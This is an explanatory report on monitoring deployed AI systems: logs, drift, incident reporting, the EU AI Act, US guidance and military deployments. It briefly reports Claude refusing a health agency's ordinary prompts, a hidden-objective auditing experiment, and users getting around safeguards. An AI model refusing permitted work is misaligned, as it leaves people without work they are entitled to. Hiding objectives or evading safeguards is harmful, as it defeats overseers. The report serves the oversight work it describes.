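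Whether updates do more good than harm depends largely on how quickly the operator notices a bad one. Suppose nine out of ten updates to the benefits office's assistant each prevent 200 wrong drafts a month, and the tenth doubles the error rate from 4% to 8%. Averaged over all ten updates, the good ones prevent 540 wrong drafts per update over three months. If staff detect and reverse the bad one in six working days, it adds an average of 114 wrong drafts per update. If detection takes 60 working days, it adds about 1,140, and the office would have been better off not updating the assistant.

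Detecting drift quickly requires enough cases. Afdideh and colleagues tested a drift detector on patients from two hospitals. With batches of 500, it recognised the second hospital's patients every time and raised no false alarms, but it was less reliable with small batches. A clinic that sees 20 patients a week would need about six months to collect 500, so it has a stronger reason to update infrequently than a benefits office with 5,000 cases a day.

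Operators also need a fallback for when neither the old version nor the new one is safe to use. Afdideh and colleagues' software decides separately whether to release a new model and whether the model already in use is still safe. In one simulation with deliberately corrupted data, it rejected the new model and raised an alarm about the old one. Either keeping the old model or releasing the new one would have been wrong, so a real hospital would have had to rely on its staff.

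The benefits office would probably do best to freeze the assistant between planned releases and write its own version of a change control plan. The plan could let the engineer on duty restrict the assistant at any time. Each change to the prompt, the model or the thresholds would have to pass tests that the office chose beforehand, both alone and in combination with other changes. The office can't fully freeze a rented model, so the plan should treat a change by the provider as a new release and require the same tests, even if the office can only run them after the change has taken effect.

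## Who can see what, and who should?

The benefits office can only correct faults that somebody notices, and the information that would reveal a fault is usually split between several organisations. The table shows what each organisation can normally see when an office rents a model, though the details depend on the contract.

| | Prompts | Outputs | Model's reasoning | Tool actions | Real-world results |
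|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Yes, if it runs the model and the contract lets it look | Same | Same | Only the model's requests and what the office's software sends back | No |
| Cloud host | They pass through its machines, but customers expect it not to read them | Same | Same | Only for tools it also hosts | No |
| Deployer | Yes | Yes | Only what the provider returns | Yes, if its software records them | Some, such as appeals |
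| User (a caseworker) | Their own requests, but rarely the standing instructions | The draft | Usually not | Only what the screen displays | Seldom |
| Outside auditor | What the others hand over | Same | Same | Same | The same, plus its own interviews |

In claim 58213, the office's software sent the model only the older of two database records. If the provider looked at the case, it would find a record of last year's income and a refusal that followed correctly from it. The office's trace shows that the database returned two records, but nothing marks the refusal as wrong. The caseworker sees a well-written letter. The claimant knows that the income figure is out of date, but she doesn't use the assistant and can't see its records.

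Rao and colleagues found the same division in their workshops and reading. They quote one work's conclusion that developers, hosts and providers "have only partial information", and another's that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer tells them. Deployers complained that they couldn't see what outside suppliers did with their data. Auditors have a similar problem. In one experiment that Rao and colleagues cite, teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. Most of this evidence consists of opinions and single cases, so it doesn't show how often faults continue because information is divided.

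A fault can be easy to fix once somebody reports it. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to solve it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Refusals are easier to notice and report than errors such as a plausible letter based on the wrong record.

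### Staff who use personal accounts

Some AI use at work leaves the employer with no record. Rao and colleagues note that staff who have an authorised AI tool may still ask a chatbot some questions through a personal account. For example, a caseworker might photograph a claimant's medical letter and ask the chatbot on her phone to explain the abbreviations. The chatbot's provider would then hold a copy of the letter under the terms of her personal account, and her office could not inspect the answer or delete the copy.

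The office's nightly comparison of payments with traces wouldn't reveal that caseworkers use personal chatbot accounts, because the payment still goes through the normal system. Nobody at the workshops estimated how common the practice is. The office could block chatbots on its own computers but not on staff's phones. It would probably achieve more by asking caseworkers what they use personal accounts for and adding those functions to the assistant.

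### Logs can leak

A full trace of a benefits claim contains payslips, an income history and perhaps a medical letter. Collecting 100,000 such traces a month in one searchable store helps investigators but also creates a target for thieves.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including secret keys to DeepSeek's systems and users' chats in plain text, which anyone could read without breaking into the chatbot. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported the problem.

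Keeping fewer logs reduces this risk, and some customers' contracts forbid the provider from keeping prompts and outputs. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that companies may be unable to share logs legally without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may prevent sharing too. But if the office's provider deletes everything immediately, its engineers can't use a response identifier from two weeks ago to investigate a bad answer. The office can keep its own copy and send the provider only the cases it wants investigated, after removing personal details the investigation doesn't need.

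Removing names often isn't enough to make a case anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite work by Chan and others showing that timestamps and details of an agent's activities can help outsiders identify its user. The benefits office handles about ten cases a minute during working hours. If it published an incident report that gave the time to the minute, a reader who knew that a neighbour's claim went through then would know the neighbour was one of about ten possible claimants. If the report also gave the claimant's age and district, that could narrow the ten to one. For most purposes, the report could give only the month.

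### Monitoring an assistant also monitors its users

The office's traces record when each caseworker opened a draft, how long they kept it open, and what they asked the assistant. To spot careless approvals, investigators need to know how long each draft was open, but a manager could use the same figures to rank staff.

That would be unfair, and it would also damage the data. Caseworkers who know managers are timing them can leave a draft open while they make coffee. They may also stop asking the assistant basic questions, or ask them from a personal account.

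The grades are also a poor way to rank people. Suppose the office has 100 caseworkers and grades 1,000 approved drafts a month, ten for each caseworker. If everyone is equally careful and 4% of approved drafts are wrong, about six caseworkers will still have at least two wrong drafts in their ten by chance, and a ranking would show them with an error rate of 20% or more.

The office should tell staff what it records and why. Managers can see figures for whole teams, provided the teams are large enough to hide individuals, and investigators can look up a name when they need to explain a particular case. A determined manager could still misuse the traces, so the office should also log who opens them.

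### Clio and what followed

Providers have a similar problem on a much larger scale. They want to know how people use their models, but the conversations are private. Anthropic built a tool for this, Clio, and described it in *Clio* (2024), published that December. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, set out its main steps:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and writes a short description without identifying details, such as "wants help appealing a benefits decision".
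2. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings.
3. It drops groups with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. A larger model then writes a title and a two-sentence summary of each remaining group from a sample of its descriptions.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more passes.

Anthropic's staff see the summaries, but the company says the tool gives them no access to raw conversations or to data about specific customers.

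The minimum group size protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides rare faults. In the benefits office, a minimum of 50 would filter out the ten cases a month in which the assistant copies strangers' details into a letter. Clio is therefore suited to finding common uses and widespread faults. The Clio paper also acknowledges that the tool can't establish what a user intended, and that conversations don't reveal the full effects on society.

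Anthropic later renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. In a pilot in spring 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only the final categories and the share of conversations in each. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo.

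Anthropic (2026) reports that when researchers worded a question badly, conversations could end up in the wrong category, and the error was hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. The outside groups first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories for Claude users' conversations. Anthropic could also withhold or alter categories, such as those that described how people had got around its safeguards. It says this affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, and that it told the researchers each time.

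According to Anthropic's appendix, the pilot included no data from business customers or from those who connect their own software to the model, so it would have revealed nothing about the benefits office.

Annamalai and colleagues also question Clio's privacy. They ran a local copy of the system on a mix of invented medical chats and real public ones. They showed that an attacker who planted conversations in the data could make the summaries expose someone else's chat. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats, with almost no wrong answers. The share fell when the system analysed more conversations.

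Anthropic commissioned Imperial College London to audit the pilot's data, and reported that the testers couldn't re-identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider that an attacker could be one of the outside researchers or their acquaintances, who might know a study's design in advance. They didn't attack the live system, so the 65% figure doesn't estimate the risk to Claude's users, but it does show that several imperfect filters in a row can all fail together.

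Some people prefer systems with formal guarantees, such as Urania. The usual guarantee is differential privacy, which means that adding or removing your conversation can multiply the probability of any published result by at most *e*^ε. If ε is 0.1, the probability can change by only about 11%, even if an attacker has planted other conversations in the data. The system does this by adding random noise, which distorts results about small groups the most.

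### Classified and isolated networks

Some deployers give the provider no access at all. A bank or a military command may run a model on a network isolated from the internet so that no one outside can read its data. The provider's row in the table then becomes "No" in every column.

The court order of August 2026 describes such an arrangement. The order arose from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Anthropic can't read the department's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software that calculates them can't block anything. Anthropic's usage policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but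 the policy was only a contract term, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

Isolation does prevent a provider from quietly replacing a model. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had warned that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. The court accepted evidence that a deployed model stays the same until somebody replaces it, and that the department and its cloud suppliers test each replacement. But an unchanged model can still become less accurate as the world changes, and on an isolated network only the deployer can detect this.

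On 28 February 2026, a US missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon had struck 1,000 targets in 24 hours using a platform that ran Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, The Next Web). He also said this use did not break Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

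Amodei's ignorance is consistent with the court's description of what Anthropic can see, and it is not evidence either way about Claude's part in the strike. To settle the question, an investigator would need records of what intelligence went into the platform, what the software did with it, and what the person who approved the strike saw on screen. The military would hold all of those records.

### Should the provider oversee military use?

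OpenAI says it should, at least in part. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives these terms for classified work:

- The models run only in the cloud, and not on devices such as drones.
- OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers, which are models that sort requests by risk. It says these let it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearance take part.
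- The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and the department may not intentionally use it for domestic surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks it. If the arrangement works as described, it gives OpenAI more visibility than Anthropic had. OpenAI doesn't explain who receives a classifier's alert on a classified network or how quickly they could act on it. OpenAI is also describing its own product, and outsiders can't inspect the deployment.

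The provider's main argument for having a say is that it knows how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its limits on its understanding of these particular models and did not mean to second-guess military expertise. Anthropic didn't think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, rejected any "veto power" for a supplier. Michael, whose concerns were more practical, feared that a hostile company could disable a model in the middle of an operation. He said Anthropic had suggested in a meeting that officials call it in real time to request an exception. Waiting for a company's permission during a battle would be dangerous. Voters can also remove a government but not a company's managers.

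The fear of sabotage had less support. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told an appeals court in April that it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch". In August, the California court found that the government had largely backed away from its claim of hidden access, and ruled that most of the government's measures against Anthropic were unlawful. The court also said that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, so the ruling doesn't decide how much oversight a provider should have. The isolation that protected the Pentagon from sabotage also kept Anthropic from checking how the Pentagon used Claude.

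The Pentagon has since found suppliers that accept broader terms. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed in May to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that the later deals appear to give the military more control. They see the dispute as a sign of how much influence private companies have gained over the conduct of war.

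Contracts that journalists obtained through a lawsuit suggest that AI companies and the Pentagon cooperate closely. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. All four call for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other. The companies were also to forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that they are good at this. A company that earns money from a deployment also has a reason to play down its dangers. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) adds that the Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates". Fewer refusals would avoid trouble like the disease agency's, but they would also remove a safeguard and make monitoring more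 important.

A provider could receive reports of how often its model misread an image, and use them to improve the next version, without having the power to halt an operation. Much of the argument treats access to information and the power to stop an operation as the same thing, but Hegseth's objection to a veto doesn't apply to such reports. Secrecy is still an obstacle, so people with clearance would have to write the reports. They should work for neither the provider nor the unit that uses the model.

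### Connecting use, incidents and effects

Outside the military, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to bring the separate pieces together. They distinguish three kinds of data:

- how widely companies and agencies have adopted a model, for example the volume of use by industry and region
- how people use a particular application, including its purpose and the tools it can reach
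- incidents and wider effects, such as wrongful refusals or lost jobs

Incident reports can mislead a regulator who doesn't also have usage data. Suppose one assistant has ten reported incidents and another has five. If the first handled a million cases and the second 100,000, the second has five times as many reported incidents per case.

Combining data also lets deployers find faults too small for one to detect alone. Suppose a provider changes its model and the share of wrong drafts rises from 4% to 4.5%. With 1,000 graded drafts a month, the benefits office can measure a change between two months only to within about 1.8 percentage points. Twenty such offices that use the same model and pool their grades can measure it to within 0.4 points, which is just enough to detect the 0.5-point rise.

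Existing data on AI incidents is patchy. Rao and colleagues found that public databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage, and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. Workshop participants weren't sure where to report a model's bad behaviour. Some harms also affect each of thousands of people so slightly that nobody would recognise an incident.

Stein and colleagues suggest starting with public reports and voluntary requests, then making the most important reporting compulsory. Voluntary reporting is quicker to arrange, but the companies that take part may not be typical. They also raise several objections to their own proposal:

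- **Privacy:** Prompts contain personal data. Totals by industry or region reveal much less, but an investigator can't use totals to connect one wrongful refusal with one model version.
- **Cost and independence:** Somebody has to pay, and monitoring that companies fund themselves can be poor.
- **Misuse:** Detailed incident reports could teach attackers what works.
- **Commercial secrecy:** Figures on use could show competitors where to expand. Some publication might be good for competition, but companies will resist it.

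Models that anyone can download create a further gap, since no provider sees what happens on a private computer.

The proposal is a position paper that tests none of this, and its best evidence comes from other industries. Accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries, and incident reports in healthcare work best when they lead to standard corrections. Governments would therefore need staff who can both collect the data and act on it.

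A modest version of this reporting would take the benefits office very little work. For each confirmed fault, it could report the model version, the month, the type of fault, the number of cases handled and the number of people affected. The report would contain no claimants' details or caseworkers' names, and another office with the same model could use it to search its own traces for the same fault.

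## What must companies do, and what do they do?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires organisations that supply or use certain AI systems to log what the systems do, keep the logs, monitor the systems in use and report serious incidents. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council postponed several of these duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), so most companies are still preparing for them.

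The duties cover two groups of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring people for credit and deciding who gets public benefits. The second, based on Annex I, is AI in products that need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. If the benefits office were in the EU, its assistant would belong to the first group.

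The Act treats an organisation as a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The office built its assistant around a rented model, so it would probably be both the assistant's provider and its deployer. The company that rents out the model would be a supplier. If the office had bought a finished assistant, the seller would be the provider and the office would have only the deployer's duties.

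| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build a system that can log events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance, following a written plan |
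| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents within 15, 10 or 2 days |

### Logs: Articles 12, 19 and 26

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

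The article specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems have to work out what to record.

The default trace of claim 58213 records events automatically but leaves out the text, so it can't reveal the duplicate-record fault and probably falls short of the article's purpose. A lawyer for the office could point out that no clause mentions retrieved records. The biometric list would suit the benefits office quite well, because it covers the database consulted and the person who approved the result.

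Articles 19 and 26 set a six-month minimum for keeping logs, unless another law, such as one on data protection, provides otherwise. The period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose. Six months is often too short for benefits claims. If the office refuses a claim on 10 January and deletes the trace on 10 July, a tribunal that hears the appeal in September won't have it. Storage is cheap, so the office should keep traces until the time for appeals has run out, if privacy law allows.

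Both articles apply only to logs the organisation controls. The model company controls the rented model's server logs, and since it isn't the provider of the assistant, neither article seems to require it to keep them. Article 25 partly remedies this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Parliament and Council added fines for breaking this rule. The office could use the agreement to settle how long the model company keeps its logs and how much notice it gives before changing the model.

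### Monitoring and suspension: Articles 26 and 72

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so a deployer that buys a system with vague instructions gets little guidance on what to watch. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, which would cover the caseworkers.

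If the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider and the authorities. The article doesn't mention milder responses. The benefits office could stop the harm without holding up nearly 5,000 cases a day by barring the assistant from drafting refusals where the database returns two records. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept that as suspension.

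Article 72 more broadly requires the provider to actively and systematically collect data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. The provider also needs a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation.

The article sets no acceptable error rate and no deadline for noticing a fault. One provider might plan to grade 50 random drafts a day and another to review a dashboard every quarter, and both could call their plans systematic. The 2026 amendments dropped a binding template for these plans. Instead, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template.

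### Incident reports: Article 73

In its draft guidelines on incident reporting, the European Commission (2025) repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident. The definition covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

Article 73 requires providers to report as soon as they establish a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It also sets outer limits, counted from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

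| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. An early report can be incomplete. Reports normally go to the national authority in the country where the incident happened, and that authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. If one company made both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office.

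The time limits for reporting an incident start only when somebody notices it. If a fault goes unnoticed for eight months, a report two weeks after its discovery is still on time. An office that monitors its system poorly will therefore have fewer incidents to report than one that monitors an equally faulty system well, and it may look safer.

The time limits also apply only to reporting, not to containment. A fault in 2% of the office's cases would affect another 1,000 people in 15 days if the office did nothing.

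After reporting, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. Engineers should therefore save the current prompt, model version, settings and traces before they roll anything back. This takes minutes and lets them protect claimants without losing evidence.

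Deciding what counts as serious will be difficult. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, written in 2024 before any provider had to apply the rules, identifies assessing that threshold uniformly as a key problem. If the assistant copied a stranger's medical details into a letter, it would probably break data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. A refusal based on last year's income is harder to classify. One such mistake may be an ordinary error that an appeal can correct, but hundreds affecting people who recently moved house might amount to discrimination against some protected group.

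### When the duties apply

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these rules. The amendments postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official explanation is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The amendments did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, so both have formally applied since 2 August 2026. They probably have little effect yet, because they cover only high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems don't apply until the later dates. Article 111 supports this reading, since it generally exempts systems already in use before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

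Under that exemption, a bank that introduces a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to meet the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, so the benefits office could run its existing assistant for more than two and a half years after the rules begin. The exemption gives organisations a reason to leave old systems alone, even ones that need repair. It is also unclear whether a deployer loses the exemption if its supplier replaces the underlying model.

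### Standards and guidelines

Articles 12 and 72 are general, and the EU relies on technical standards written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to fill in the details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirements unless they have evidence otherwise.

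The relevant European draft for logging is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out to national members for comment in May 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that a related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was further along and had reached its final draft by June. Neither was finished at that point, so a company designing its logs then could follow the drafts but had no guarantee that the final versions would match.

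The quality management standard is further along. Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists EN 18286:2026 as published, but the standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed and listed it.

The European Commission's guidance has been late too. Article 73 required guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025, and the Commission issued a draft for comment on 26 September. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also in draft in July 2026. A company can add logging before it knows whether its system is high-risk.

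### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification shows

Many suppliers advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate means that an outside auditor examined the organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures and found that they met the standard. The standard covers monitoring and event logs, but each organisation sets its own objectives and largely decides how to meet them.

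The certificate doesn't establish that a particular AI system is accurate or safe. An auditor might confirm that the office reviews its error rate every month without judging whether a rate of 4% is acceptable. Each certificate also has a stated scope, so a buyer should check that it covers the product being sold.

Certification also doesn't give a company the Act's presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 for that purpose. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it targets Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The standard would leave the specific logging requirements of Article 12 to other standards.

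### US bank supervisors' guidance

Banks have monitored statistical models for much longer than most companies have used language models. The main US guidance dated from 2011. In April 2026, three supervisors replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance describes continuing monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change. It also describes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what later happened. Suppose a model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, and 5% do. If the difference exceeds the bank's limit, the bank should consider adjusting the model, recalibrating it or building a new one. A good monitoring plan may also include procedures for responding to problems.

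Two other ideas in the guidance would be useful outside banking. The first is "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get it changed. The second is that the same principles apply to models from outside vendors. A bank may not receive the vendor's code or data, but it should still monitor the results and check that the model suits its purpose.

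The new guidance is explicitly unenforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. This flexibility makes sense for a small model with little influence on lending, but it also makes the guidance a weak guarantee that a given bank monitors its models well.

The guidance on model risk does not cover generative or agentic AI. The supervisors explain in a footnote that these models are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a bank's ordinary credit score but not an assistant that uses a language model to draft loan refusals, though both may affect the same applicant. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative systems remain subject to the general expectations for managing risk in banks. As of July, the supervisors planned to ask for public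 comments on banks' use of AI but had not yet done so, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

A bank could apply the guidance's principles to its language models anyway. Outcomes analysis would be the hardest to transfer. A bank can check a credit model against whether borrowers repay, but it would need people to grade the reasoning in a letter that a language model wrote.

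### What companies do in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) is one of the few independent studies of how companies run agents. It is based on a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on deployed agents, and 20 detailed interviews with deployment teams. It found that 68% of the production agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

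Companies in the study made agents reliable mostly through the design of the whole system, and less through advances in the underlying algorithms. The benefits office's assistant resembles these agents because it takes about five steps, and then a caseworker has to approve the draft.

Limiting an agent this way reduces the damage it can do between checks and makes the result depend on how carefully people check. "Human evaluation" can mean anything from careful grading of a random sample to a developer trying a few prompts, so we can't infer from the 74% how many companies could detect a gradual decline.

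These figures are also rough. Even in a random sample, a result of 68% from 86 respondents would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and this sample was not random because people volunteered for a survey about agents. Companies may have loosened their limits since 2025.

Figures on tracing come largely from companies that sell tracing software. LangChain, which sells software for building and tracing agents, surveyed more than 1,300 people in late 2025. About 89% reported some form of observability for their agents, and 62% could inspect individual steps. Only 52% evaluated their agents on prepared test cases, and 37% evaluated them in live use.

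LangChain's readers and customers are probably more likely than other companies to trace their agents, so the first two figures are likely too high for companies in general. This bias is less likely to explain the gap between tracing and evaluation, since LangChain sells tools for both. At least a quarter of respondents could apparently inspect an agent's steps but did not evaluate its live work. If one of them ran the benefits office, staff could reconstruct a wrongful refusal after a complaint but would be unlikely to find it before then.

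Buyers also struggle to find out what a product offers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23. A year earlier, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found in *The AI Agent Index* that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but much less about how they managed the risks.

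Both indexes rely heavily on public information, so they measure disclosure. A developer might test and monitor its agent thoroughly without publishing anything. But a deployer that has to monitor the product "on the basis of the instructions for use" needs some information about that testing and monitoring before it buys.

### Do logging duties produce safety or paperwork?

An office could meet most of these duties and still miss the duplicate-record fault. It could log every case, keep the logs for six months, write a monitoring plan and train its caseworkers without comparing a sample of drafts with the right decisions. If the same staff write the plan and grade the drafts, the paperwork may leave them less time for grading.

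*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that many mid-sized companies have a record-keeping policy but can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Some offer an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight. More convincing evidence would show who reviews the system, what makes them intervene, and what they did the last time it behaved abnormally. The article illustrates these gaps but doesn't count the companies that have them.

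The main argument for the duties is that nobody can prove a fault without records. The claimant in case 58213 could show that her income had fallen, but not that the assistant had read an old record. The office could blame a typing mistake, and the model company could blame the office's database. The trace would show the cause, and a regulator could also use it to check whether the office knew about the fault and let it continue.

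That argument is strongest for Articles 12, 19 and 26, because lost records cannot be replaced and storing them is cheap. It is weaker for a monitoring plan, which an office can write without looking at any cases. Regulators could make both the records and the plan more useful by asking for results. An inspector might pick a refusal from five months ago and ask the office to show which record the model received, which version of the model answered and what the caseworker saw. The inspector could then ask how many drafts staff graded last month, how many were wrong, and what the office changed in response.

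## How do public agencies watch their own AI systems?

People claiming benefits can't go to another benefits office if its software gives them a wrong answer, the way bank customers can switch banks. Governments therefore usually owe people reasons for a refusal and a chance to appeal, and both require a record of how the decision was made. Companies are also warned of a problem when they lose customers because their product has got worse, but a benefits office has just as many claimants however bad its letters are.

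Agencies often depend on AI that somebody else built. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents identify people with an app called Mobile Fortify, which sends faces and fingerprints to matching systems at another agency, Customs and Border Protection. ICE states that it doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the models that do the matching, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). When agencies buy from companies, rules on AI apply in addition to the ordinary purchasing rules. The Federation of American Scientists points out that agencies and suppliers can struggle to tell when in a purchase to assess the risks.

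Skilled staff are also scarce. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let agents work alone only with minimal privileges, good risk management and continuous monitoring of networks and tools. Network monitoring might catch an agent that contacts an unfamiliar server, but it wouldn't detect a refusal based on last year's income. An agency that can't check every case can still grade a random sample to look for such errors.

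### What M-25-21 requires

The main US federal rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum covers executive agencies, but not AI in national security systems, and its safeguards don't apply to the intelligence agencies.

The safeguards cover only "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including fraud detection, patient diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding eligibility for benefits. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

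A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But under a footnote, AI can be part of a listed process without being high-impact if its output isn't a "principal basis" for the decision. If the benefits office were a federal agency, a manager could argue that the caseworker's judgement is the real basis for each refusal. That would be hard to believe if the caseworker approved forty drafts in a morning.

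Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

| Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect real conditions. An agency that can't see inside a model may query it and study the answers |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer who didn't help develop the system comments, and an official signs to accept the risk |
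| Continuing monitoring | Testing and periodic human review, where feasible |
| Training | Regular training for operators on the particular system |
| Human oversight | Oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeals | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate |

Agencies must design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after release, and changes in its data or in how people use it. This would cover a provider replacing its model without notice, or a new savings limit. Agencies must also look for performance and security problems, including breaches of privacy and civil rights law, and then act to reduce the harm. They have to make the process traceable only "where possible".

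OMB does not set a frequency, sample size or acceptable error rate for these checks. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the memorandum also sets no minimum period for keeping logs. In August 2026 the National Archives issued guidance on when agencies should preserve AI material. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that the guidance offers no single approach for all agencies, so agencies will largely decide for themselves what to keep.

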